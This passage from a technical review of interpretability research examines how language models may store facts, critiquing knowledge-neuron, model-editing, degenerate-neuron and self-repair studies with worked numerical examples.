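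Defenders of knowledge neurons can still reasonably reply that a method that finds influential neurons for any blank should find them for grammar too, and that this doesn't make it wrong about facts. Facts might even depend more on individual neurons than grammar does. BERT saw agreement between determiners and nouns very often in training and may have learned many overlapping ways to get it right, while it may have seen a particular birthplace only a few times. This is speculation, but unless it is ruled out, the 5.2 percent for grammar can't replace a measurement on facts.

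Still, the grammar neurons weaken the case for fact neurons. The plural neuron responds to a general property of the missing word, like neuron D in the earlier example, so the search for fact neurons probably finds neurons of this kind too.

### Edits under synonyms and reversed questions

The rest of the case against stored knowledge comes from edits with ROME, so it concerns whole layers. Niu and colleagues tested whether an edit carries over to a synonym and to the same fact in reverse. In one synonym test, they changed the field of the philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics and then prompted the model with "Anaxagoras is a". The edit passed if "linguist" was now more probable than "philosopher". In one symmetry test, they changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome and prompted the model with "Rome is the capital of". The edit passed if "Canada" was more probable than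 "Italy".

| Model | Test | Works on the edited prompt | Carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work to occupation | 99.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Country's capital, reversed | 99.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital's country, reversed | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Field of work to occupation | 100% | 58.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Country's capital, reversed | 100% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Capital's country, reversed | 100% | 33.4% |

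The synonym scores are a real weakness, because someone who works in linguistics is normally a linguist. The symmetry test is harder to interpret. The edit doesn't target the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, yet the model passes only if it stops giving that correct answer. ROME also ties the new answer to the name "Canada", which is missing from a prompt that begins with "Rome", so the edit is hard to use in reverse.

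Models trained in the ordinary way often fail to reverse facts too, so this failure is not unique to edited MLPs. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the models were then given the description, they were no more likely to produce the name than a random word.

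It may depend on how a model represents relations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained small transformers on the family relations of invented people. All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could infer reversed facts that they had not seen. In a successful model, a matrix M for each relation could score whether two people stood in that relation:

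score = sᵀMo

Here s and o are the model's vectors for the two people, and swapping the rows and columns of M gives the reverse relation. Edits carried over to reversed and related facts in models with this structure but not in models without it, even when the edit itself had worked. Both kinds of model could recall the training facts, so failing the symmetry test doesn't show that a fact is missing.

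*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether a model has a fact available and whether a particular question retrieves it. Diffusion language models can fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence, but an edit fitted to one direction of a fact can still fail when the fact is queried in the other direction.

### The dispute over the word "knowledge"

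Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but don't amount to knowledge of grammar or facts. The ablations support part of this by showing that a neuron can strongly influence a choice but rarely decide it, and that its influence can extend beyond the grammatical category that seems to describe it. Niu and colleagues add that the rest of the model makes the final decision. But the rest of BERT includes more than 36,000 other MLP neurons, so the ablations can't show that the MLPs as a whole lack the information.

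The claim that these patterns aren't knowledge depends on a demanding definition, under which a model that knows something must also accept rewordings and consequences of it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) show how hard such a standard is for a model to meet. One of the five definitions they take from philosophy requires a true belief to fit with everything else the model believes. Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. By this definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, although it answers correctly when asked. This is a failure of the whole model, so it doesn't show whether the MLPs store the answer.

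Fierro and colleagues also point out an inconsistency in editing studies. Researchers usually say a model knows a fact if it completes one sentence correctly, but they judge an edit by whether it extends to paraphrases. Experts don't agree on the right standard. In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 54 percent of the philosophers said current language models don't know things and 11 percent said they do. The computer scientists were split, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent saying yes.

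Much of the research on stored facts uses a far weaker definition of knowledge. In *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) say a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. They also list grammar alongside facts as something models memorize. By that definition, a neuron that helps BERT choose "those" over "that" could hold part of BERT's knowledge of English, even though BERT usually chooses correctly without it.

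## Different wordings of one fact, different neurons

A neuron that stores the capital of Ireland should matter both for "The capital of Ireland is" and for "Ireland's capital city is". Dai and colleagues discarded neurons that their search identified for too few wordings, so their results can't show how much the neurons for different wordings normally overlap. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) dropped that filter and measured the overlap. (They are a different team from the one that tracked how components change during further training.) They found very little overlap for most facts and concluded that knowledge neurons often belong to a particular query rather than to the fact.

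### Measuring the overlap

They studied GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 27,610 facts from ParaRel, the dataset that Dai and colleagues had used. In one GPT-2 example, changing "has" to "holds" in "Christoph Ahlhaus, who has the position of" gave different neurons for the answer "mayor". The same change made little difference to the neurons for Suleiman I, whose position was "Shah".

For each fact, they ran the search separately on every wording and computed a consistency score:

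consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

Suppose the search gives these results for Ireland:

| Wording | Neurons found |
|---|---|
| "The capital of Ireland is" | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| "Ireland's capital city is" | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| "Ireland, whose capital is" | 1, 7, 8 |

Two of the eight different neurons (1 and 2) appear more than once, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. A stricter score that counted only neurons found for every wording would be 1/8. Chen and colleagues preferred the lenient version because the search may miss a neuron on one wording.

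They called a fact consistent if its score was above a threshold and inconsistent if it was below. The main threshold was 0.1. They repeated the whole analysis with two other attribution methods. The table gives the results at the main threshold, with average scores from the method of Dai and colleagues.

| Model | Inconsistent by the method of Dai and colleagues | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score, consistent facts | Average score, inconsistent facts |
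|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Even the "consistent" facts have low scores. In Llama 3, about five in six of their neurons appeared for only one wording.

### Erasing the neurons for one wording

Chen and colleagues also erased the neurons by setting their output weights to zero, because low overlap between lists of neurons doesn't show that the model depends on different neurons. They erased either the neurons found for a single wording or the union, which is every neuron found for any wording of the fact. The table shows how often Llama 3 then failed to give the right answer.

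| Facts | Neurons erased | Wrong on that wording | Wrong on paraphrases | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | one wording's | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Consistent | the union | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | one wording's | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | the union | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording of a consistent fact damaged recall on its paraphrases as much as on the wording itself, but for inconsistent facts it hardly affected the paraphrases. GPT-2 showed the same pattern even more clearly, with failure rates for inconsistent facts of 50 percent on the wording and 9 percent on its paraphrases.

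Erasing the union made Llama 3 fail on 40 percent of the paraphrases of inconsistent facts, but it also changed half of the model's answers to unrelated questions and doubled its perplexity on ordinary text. The paraphrases were affected no more than everything else, so the result can't show that the union was necessary for that fact in particular. When the researchers edited a union to turn Ahlhaus from a mayor into a general, the model's output mixed army, navy and mayoral posts.

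Erasing the neurons found for one wording of a fact made Llama 3 fail on that wording only about a third of the time. Also erasing the neurons found for all the other wordings raised the failure rate by only two percentage points. So for most of these facts, the neurons weren't necessary even for the wording used to find them.

### Necessary for a query, necessary for a fact

In the remaining third of cases, the neurons do seem to be necessary, and the paraphrases help to show whether they are necessary for the fact or only for a particular query. A set of neurons is necessary for a query if removing it stops the model from giving the answer to that wording, and necessary for the fact only if the model no longer gives the answer to any wording.

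Suppose neuron E is active only on "The capital of Ireland is", neuron F is active only on "Ireland's capital city is", and each adds 4 to the log-odds of "Dublin" when active. The rest of the model contributes −1 on both prompts.

| Neuron removed | Log-odds on "The capital of Ireland is" | Log-odds on "Ireland's capital city is" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| E | −1 | 3 |
| F | 3 | −1 |
| E and F | −1 | −1 |

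Without E, the model no longer answers "Dublin" to the first prompt, but it can still produce the fact when the question is worded differently. An experimenter who used only the first prompt would wrongly conclude that the model needs E to recall the fact. Neurons A and B in the earlier example were active on the same prompt, and each could make up for the loss of the other there. E and F differ because no other neuron makes up for the loss of E on the first prompt.

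This distinction makes it much harder to show that neurons are necessary for recalling a fact than most ablation experiments suggest. A fact can be worded in an unlimited number of ways, and if each wording relied on its own neurons, no small set would be necessary for the fact. So when ablation makes a model fail on one wording, researchers have to test others as well.

### How much of the result comes from the method

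The 77 percent figure depends on the threshold Chen and colleagues chose. They also tried Otsu's threshold, which is computed from the scores to make the two resulting groups differ as much as possible. With that threshold, all three methods classified 53 percent of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2 and 70 percent in each Llama model. They report a highly significant difference between the two groups, but this doesn't show that there are two kinds of fact, because any list of scores cut in two will have a higher average above the cut than below it.

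The overlap is low regardless of the threshold. Across both groups, the average score is about 0.13 in GPT-2, 0.11 in Llama 2 and 0.05 in Llama 3. But the score also depends on how many wordings a fact has. Suppose the search finds the same four neurons for every wording of a fact, and each wording adds five neurons that it finds only once. With four wordings, the score is 4 / (4 + 20), or 0.17, and the fact counts as consistent. With nine wordings, roughly the average in ParaRel, the score is 4 / (4 + 45), or 0.08, and the fact counts as inconsistent, even though the search still finds the same four neurons every time.

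Stray neurons are a concern because attribution scores are unstable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two attribution methods on the same tasks and models. The two methods picked sets of neurons with an overlap of only 0.16 (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set). Choosing neurons with a cutoff makes this worse, since a tiny change in a neuron's score can move it across the cutoff. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show that better approximations wouldn't remove the problem entirely. They calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, without using gradients, and these effects still varied a lot from one sentence to the next.

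Chen and colleagues cite the agreement among their three methods as evidence that the result isn't a quirk of any one of them. In Llama 3, the methods classed 84, 85 and 82 percent of facts as inconsistent. All three classed the same 77 percent as inconsistent, which is close to the maximum possible overlap of 82 percent and well above the 59 percent or so expected if the methods were independent, so the classification isn't random noise.

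But all three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so they could easily share a bias. One is the method of Dai and colleagues, another was designed to score words by masking them one at a time, and the third replaces the zero baseline with the activations from an empty sentence. They also used the same wordings, so a fact with many templates would tend to score low on all three. The methods could also agree that a fact is inconsistent while finding different neurons for it.

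A high consistency score can also be misleading. Neuron D in the earlier example responds whenever the next word should be a city name, so it would raise the score for the Ireland fact. The all-purpose neurons that Balogh found in GPT-2 would also raise it. Comparing the overlap between wordings of one fact with the overlap between different facts would have shown how much of the consistency came from such neurons.

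The best evidence that wording really matters comes from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), which has a better control for noise. The study found the important connections separately for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap in connections within each group and almost none between them. Noise in the attribution would have reduced the overlap within the groups as well. This experiment concerned grammar and connections between whole components, so it doesn't confirm the figures for facts and neurons, but it makes a real effect of wording more plausible.

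### A set that works across wordings

Another result from Chen and colleagues complicates their own conclusion. They looked for neurons that score well on all of a fact's wordings, using this formula:

score = 0.7 × (average attribution across wordings) − 0.3 × (standard deviation across wordings)

They then erased the neurons that scored more than 0.3 times the highest score. For inconsistent facts, this made Llama 3 fail on 34 percent of the original wordings and 30 percent of the paraphrases. The model kept 88 percent of its unrelated answers, and its perplexity rose by only 9 percent.

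Chen and colleagues present this as an application of their theory, but it also counts against the theory's strong form. A single set of neurons affected the paraphrases of "inconsistent" facts as much as the neurons found with one wording affected the paraphrases of consistent facts. Inconsistent facts evidently have neurons that matter across wordings, and the search on a single wording mostly missed them. This test reused paraphrases from the set used to choose the neurons, so the effect on new wordings may be smaller.

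*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found similarly little overlap between the neurons chosen for different examples of a task. In a typical case, only about 4 percent of the neurons chosen for one example were also chosen for at least half of the others. Yet zeroing these recurring neurons usually harmed performance on the task far more than zeroing random ones. Searching for stable neurons can also succeed where searching for influential ones fails. Yona and colleagues selected for stability and found neurons that respond to a person even when the name is misspelled or replaced by an alias.

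Chen and colleagues suggest that models may be consistent in how they store the facts they have mastered best. Comparing models doesn't obviously support this, since Llama 3 is far more capable than GPT-2 but stores many more facts inconsistently. But it also has over ten times as many neurons, which gives a search more chances to pick different ones.

### Does attention choose the neurons?

To explain how one fact could have several sets of neurons, Chen and colleagues propose that a model associates each query with its own set of neurons, and that attention selects the right set. They call this the query localization assumption. On this view, "The capital of China is" and "China's capital is" activate different neurons, and either set can produce "Beijing".

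The first supporting experiment suppressed or amplified several sets of neurons while the model answered one wording of a fact. Changing that wording's own neurons had a large effect on the probability of the answer. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons of other wordings had a much smaller effect, especially when those neurons were common to all the other wordings. The comparison with these common neurons is weak, because a fact with a consistency score near 0.03 may have hardly any of them to suppress.

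Next, the researchers picked out the token positions that received a lot of attention from a given head, which they call "knowledge synapses", and suppressed or strengthened that attention. Suppressing it lowered the activations of the wording's own knowledge neurons and the probability of the right answer. The activations of random neurons and of the neurons for other wordings changed little. Strengthening the attention affected the answer much less, and the researchers took this as a sign that attention was already selecting the right neurons.

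These results show that the neurons depend on attention, but a model with one fixed set of neurons per fact would behave the same way, because cutting off the information about China should weaken any neuron at the end of the prompt that responds to it. The threshold for a "synapse" was also low, at 0.3 times the average attention a position received, so the intervention wasn't confined to a few strong links. Strengthening attention could have had a small effect because an answer that is already probable has little room to become more so. A more direct test would give the model one wording with the attention pattern from another, and check whether the model then used the other wording's neurons.

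### Neurons or features

The overlap may also be low because individual neurons are the wrong unit to measure. In the earlier example with four neurons and six capitals, neurons 1 and 2 together represented "Dublin", and each also helped represent other capitals. A researcher who scored neurons one at a time might identify neuron 1 for one wording and neuron 2 for another, even though the model used the same pair both times.

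A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such combinations. It is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from a much larger list. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, compared ablating knowledge neurons with ablating strongly active features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the smaller model, removing the neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 45 percent. Removing features of the MLP activations lowered it by 73 percent, and removing features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered it by 85 percent.

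The comparison favors features in two ways unrelated to facts. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with an imperfect reconstruction that lacked it, so errors in the reconstruction could add to the damage. The residual stream also contains the output of attention and of all earlier layers, so removing one of its features can delete information that didn't come from the neurons being compared.

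The group also trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as phone numbers and home addresses, each worded six ways, and then tried to erase the facts by setting MLP weights to zero. One method zeroed the output weights of knowledge neurons, and the other zeroed the individual weights that contributed most to the chosen features.

| Model | Weights chosen by | Wrong on that wording | Wrong on paraphrases | Right on unrelated questions |
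|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | features | 81% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | neurons | 62% | 25% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | features | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | neurons | 58% | 20% | 20% |

Choosing weights by features also raised perplexity only about a third as much as choosing them by neurons. The advantage on paraphrases is large, and it fits the idea that a feature captures something common to several wordings. But the two methods also searched differently, choosing features by activity and neurons by integrated gradients, and the feature method still zeroed weights in the neurons' own output vectors. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the feature method chooses weights better than that neurons play no part in storage. Phone numbers learned in a short burst of extra training may also be stored differently from facts a model met throughout its original training.

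Later work found that neurons do much better with a different search. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, again on matching verbs to subjects. With integrated gradients, they needed somewhat more neurons than features to account for the model's choices. With another attribution method that difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly. They also found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, a step in working out the state's capital, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them. Transcoders, a tool related to autoencoders, learn features that imitate what an MLP computes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that some of these features each track a single neuron in what they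 respond to, what they add and when they are active.

When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its analysis with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, the features that mattered were only slightly more consistent across examples than neurons were. Wu and colleagues also found no strong evidence that training a model to use fewer connections makes it rely on the same ones for every template.

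## Sets of neurons that can stand in for one another

In the Dublin example, the model still answers correctly if it loses either neuron A or neuron B, but not if it loses both. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) searched for sets like this in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, before they compared neurons across wordings. They called the members "degenerate knowledge neurons" and concluded that different neurons can store the same fact.

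### Two conditions and a search for pairs

In biology, different structures are degenerate if they can do the same job. Chen and colleagues applied this idea to the knowledge neurons that a variant of integrated gradients finds for a fact. Let P be the probability of the right answer when all of these neurons are working. A set of them is degenerate if it meets two conditions:

- P − P(without some members) ≤ T_low, whichever members are missing
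- P − P(without the whole set) > T_high

T_low is the largest drop in probability that counts as negligible, and T_high is the smallest that counts as large. In the Dublin example, removing A or B alone lowers the probability by 0.112, and removing both lowers it by 0.724. With T_low at 0.15 and T_high at 0.5, A and B form a degenerate set.

Checking every set takes one model run per set, and n knowledge neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than a million for twenty. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that every degenerate set has exactly two members. They first removed each neuron alone and kept as candidates those whose removal reduced recall only a little. They then removed every pair of candidates and kept the pairs whose joint removal reduced recall a lot. This takes at most 55 runs for ten neurons and 210 for twenty.

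The shortcut misses larger sets. If a third neuron also added 3 to the log-odds of "Dublin", removing any two of the three would lower its probability by only 0.12. The search would find nothing, even though removing all three would make the model answer "Cork".

### Why a degenerate neuron isn't a spare

A redundant neuron is a duplicate that could be permanently deleted without loss. Chen and colleagues argue that degenerate neurons overlap only partly, because each may also serve facts that the others don't. Suppose A also helps the model recall Ireland's currency, and B helps it recall where James Joyce was born. Deleting A doesn't affect the model's answer about the capital but may damage its answer about the currency. The overlap also differs from compensation by later layers, which change their output after damage, whereas A and B each contribute the same amount whether or not the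 other is present.

The idea is plausible, and in the earlier code with four neurons and six capitals, each neuron similarly serves three facts. But the 2023 study doesn't test the idea directly. A direct test would remove one member of a pair and measure the effect on other facts.

### What the 2023 experiments measured

Chen and colleagues found degenerate pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, using facts in English and Chinese. Because a multilingual model might hold one copy of a fact per language, they repeated the search in ordinary BERT and GPT-2 and found pairs there too.

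They don't report how far the probability of the right answer fell when they removed a pair. The first version of their next paper, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for GPT-2 on a different set of facts. Removing one neuron of a pair raised that probability by 0.8 percent on average, and removing both lowered it by only 0.9 percent. Either the threshold for a "large" drop was very low or the search worked less well on these facts. Either way, such pairs are weak evidence that GPT-2 stores facts twice.

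The main 2023 experiment used degenerate neurons to detect false statements. For each relation, such as "capital of", the researchers collected the degenerate neurons that recurred across many facts. They judged a new statement true if these neurons' average activation score was high enough. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of "true" verdicts that were right with the share of true statements that were judged true. On English facts, the method scored 0.54 in multilingual BERT and 0.43 in multilingual GPT, compared with 0.36 and 0.02 for asking the model directly.

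That comparison favors the neurons because the models called nearly every statement true. Always answering "true" on an even mix of true and false statements would score 0.67, more than any of the English results. In 2024, Chen and colleagues added a fairer comparison, with ordinary knowledge neurons. Degenerate neurons scored 0.508 in GPT-2 and 0.502 in Llama 2 7B, while ordinary ones scored 0.500 and 0.468. However, reading activations tests what neurons encode, not whether one can replace another.

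### Groups of any size

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, no longer limits degenerate sets to pairs of single neurons and allows their members to be groups of neurons of any size. The answer must be about as probable with any one group working as with all of them, and far less probable with none working. When each group is a single neuron, this matches the earlier definition, since removing all members but one is a partial removal.

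To find the groups, the researchers cluster the knowledge neurons by how strongly the model's weights connect them. The distance between two neurons in neighboring layers is 1 divided by the size of their connection weight. For neurons in layers further apart, it is the length of the shortest route through other knowledge neurons. Neurons in the same layer count as infinitely far apart. The researchers gradually raise a distance limit, so that more neurons join clusters, and select the clusters that stay unchanged over a wide range of limits. They then discard any that give the right answer a probability below 0.3 when active. They acknowledge that the distance ignores the sign of a weight, so a neuron that strongly inhibits another counts as close to it.

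They tested GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on facts that can change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. The 2024 version gives the average drop in the answer's probability in GPT-2 for the new method and three standard ways of clustering the same knowledge neurons.

| Clustering method | Some groups removed | All groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 9.3% | 55.6% |
| K-means | 34.4% | 38.9% |
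| DBSCAN | 23.9% | 34.7% |
| Hierarchical | 20.8% | 30.8% |

The new method finds groups that fit the definition much better, partly because the last step of the search discards any group that can't keep the answer at a probability of 0.3. That step helps explain the small drops in the first column, but not the large drop in the second. The other rows show that knowledge neurons don't look interchangeable under every grouping. With K-means, removing some groups did nearly as much damage as removing all of them.

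The final version reports a score for how sudden the last drop is:

score = |drop with all groups removed − average drop with some removed| / standard deviation of the drops with some removed

For sets of two groups, the score is the difference between the two drops in percentage points. The new method averaged 26.8 in GPT-2, compared with 8.7 for the next best method, and 11.6 in Llama 2, compared with 10.5. A small effect can still produce a high score. Drops of 1.0 and 1.2 percent followed by a final drop of 3 percent score 19, while drops of 10 and 20 percent followed by 60 percent score 9. The answer can still rank first after a fall of 55.6 percent.

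### Do these sets make recall more robust?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether degenerate sets help a model answer questions that contain errors. After training the models until they had learned the facts, they replaced, added or deleted a token in each question. With all neurons working, these errors lowered the answer's probability only slightly. Zeroing the degenerate neurons increased the drop to about 30 to 50 percent, more than zeroing other knowledge neurons or random neurons did. Doubling the activations of the degenerate neurons corrected some answers that the errors had made wrong, about twice as many as doubling the activations of other knowledge neurons did.

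The increased sensitivity to errors can occur even if the neurons don't cover for one another. Suppose a spelling mistake lowers the log-odds of "Dublin" by 2. With A and B working, the log-odds fall from 5 to 3 and the probability falls by 4 percent. Without A, the log-odds fall from 2 to 0 and the probability falls by 43 percent. Removing any neuron that supports an answer brings the model closer to the point where a small disturbance greatly lowers the answer's probability. The comparison with other knowledge neurons therefore helps only if those neurons supported the answer equally strongly to begin with.

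In another experiment, the researchers taught Llama 2 new facts by training only the degenerate neurons. It then correctly answered 68.2 percent of questions about the new facts and 62.9 percent of those about older ones. Training the whole model gave 69.2 and 35.7 percent, and training other knowledge neurons gave 64.7 and 60.8 percent. As with editing, this is evidence about where new facts can be added, which may not be where the old ones were stored.

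### What a single ablation can miss

A neuron whose removal has no effect may still carry the fact or belong to a set that the model needs, and only joint removals can rule out such a set. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested every joint removal in one small group of neurons, though for grammar instead of facts. Six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, spread over six layers, promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers zeroed every other MLP neuron in those layers, except four that matter on many kinds of prompt, and then tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the six.

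The measure of damage was KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-word probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the originals.

| Neurons of the six still working | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Four, without the strongest neuron and its best partner | 0.65 |
| Three, also without a certain third neuron | 2.20 |
| The strongest neuron alone | 0.68 |
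| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron recovers most of the behavior by itself, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" and point out that a group can be necessary even if no single neuron in it is. But in a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### The same pattern without duplicate storage

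A degenerate set is a good reason to distrust single ablations, but it is much weaker evidence that its members store the same fact. In the example, A and B meet both conditions even though their contributions to the log-odds add up. The sudden drop appears only when the log-odds are converted into a probability. KL divergence has the same problem. It is 0.10 without A and 1.27 without both neurons, although removing both takes away only twice as much support.

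A pair of true substitutes would behave differently. Suppose neurons A and B both feed a later neuron that switches fully on when either is active and then adds 6 to the log-odds.

| Neurons removed | Log-odds if A and B add up | Log-odds if A and B are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 |
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| A and B | −1 | −1 |

Both pairs pass the test for a degenerate set. To tell them apart, an experimenter can compare the joint effect on the log-odds with the two single effects:

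interaction = drop without both − drop without A − drop without B

The interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 for the pair that adds up and 6 − 0 − 0 = 6 for the substitutes. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most effects of such interventions are roughly additive in logits, so addition is a reasonable first guess. The choice of measure also matters. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of the subject stood out much more in GPT-2 XL when the researchers measured probability than when they measured logit difference.

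The published drops allow a rough check. For sets of two groups in GPT-2, removing one group lowered the probability by 7.9 percent on average, and removing both lowered it by 53 percent. If two equal contributions added up, removing both should lower it by about 16 percent from a starting probability of 0.5, by 20 percent from 0.9 and by 48 percent from 0.99. Addition alone explains the GPT-2 result only if the model was almost certain of its answers. That seems unlikely, since even the larger GPT-2 XL gave correct answers an average probability of 27 percent in the causal tracing experiments. So some of these groups probably interact. In Llama 2, the difference between the two drops was 12.8 percentage points, which addition could easily produce.

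### Testing what the members have in common

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured such effects in logits. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected twelve neurons and zeroed all 4,096 combinations of them. Zeroing all twelve reduced the lead of the right option by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. The effects were almost perfectly additive, with no noticeable interaction between any pair. For eight of the ten questions, zeroing either of two subsets with no neuron in common produced at least half of the full effect. Different neurons can thus have interchangeable effects without compensating for one another's loss.

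These neurons also showed no sign of storing the capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with values from questions about other capitals, the lead barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on rather than information about a particular country.

Neurons like D in the earlier example could easily form a degenerate set of this kind. Suppose two neurons each raise every city's logit by 4, and the logit for "Dublin" is 7 higher than the logit for "a" with both neurons, 3 higher with only one, and 1 lower with neither. The two neurons meet both conditions for the capital of Ireland, and probably for most other capitals, without carrying information about any country. This is a real risk for neurons found with integrated gradients, since Balogh found that the same few neurons scored highly on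 nearly every factual prompt in GPT-2 Small.

Yavuz's second experiment used questions with two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activations of twelve neurons from the question about the country often made three small models answer "France" instead of "Paris". Separate subsets of these neurons could each cause such a change in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of 13 where it had a large lead. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the data, but the pattern is what we would expect if the neurons' effects add up, because fewer neurons are needed to overturn a small lead. Only about 1 percent of neuron pairs interacted noticeably. However, the selection favored neurons that had effects on their own, so the experiment could have missed true substitutes, which may have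 no effect when removed alone.

A nonzero interaction would not prove that two neurons store the same fact, since compensation by later layers can also produce one. The experimenter would have to show that each neuron carries the fact. One test is to replace the activations of A and B, separately and together, with their values from "The capital of France is" and check whether "Dublin" becomes less likely. Another is to switch off both neurons, restore each one alone, and check on several wordings whether this brings back "Dublin" in particular or just raises the logits of cities in general. To show that the neurons are degenerate and not spare, the experimenter would also have to remove each one alone and find other facts that the model then recalls less well.

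## Later layers that compensate, and neurons whose removal helps

Later layers can compensate for an ablated component, making it look unimportant. Ablation can also make the right answer more likely, as it did when Balogh zeroed the highest-scoring neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. In both cases, the change in the answer is a poor measure of what the component normally contributes.

### Direct and total effects

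The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the answer's logit when the experimenter holds every other component at its normal output. The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond. An ordinary ablation experiment measures the total effect, and the difference between the two is compensation:

total effect = direct effect + compensation

*The Hydra Effect* calculates compensation from the contributions of the later attention and MLP layers to the answer's logit:

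compensation = sum over later layers of (contribution after the ablation − contribution before)

Suppose an experimenter removes an attention layer that adds 2 to the logit of "Dublin". The numbers are invented.

| Component | Normal contribution | Contribution after the ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
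| Late MLP layer | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The direct effect is −2, but the total effect is only −0.6 because compensation restores 1.4, or 70 percent of the loss. An attention layer that supports the answer more and an MLP that opposes it less each provide half of this compensation.

### Compensation during factual recall

*The Hydra Effect* studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output at the last position with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured the logit of the model's leading answer.

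If losing a layer also disrupts the layers that use its output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. It was also quite regular there, with the direct effect at layer 23 accounting for 92 percent of the variation in compensation between prompts. The earliest layers, by contrast, had large total effects but almost no direct effect, presumably because so many later layers use their output.

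Late MLP layers also often lowered the leading answer's score. When an ablation removed some of the attention layers' support for that answer, these MLPs lowered its score less. By layer 23, this smaller reduction accounted for nearly all of the compensation, and other attention layers contributed very little.

This model has such backups even though Google DeepMind trained it without dropout, an earlier explanation for them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The researchers speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network even without dropout, which would reward robustness, but they didn't test this.

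Ablation can still test whether neurons are necessary for recall when later layers compensate for their removal. If the model still answers correctly, the neurons weren't necessary, but they may normally contribute to the answer, just as a brain region may normally contribute to an ability that survives damage to it.

### How complete the repair is

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. It found self-repair in several families of models, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head's contribution, so removing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit.

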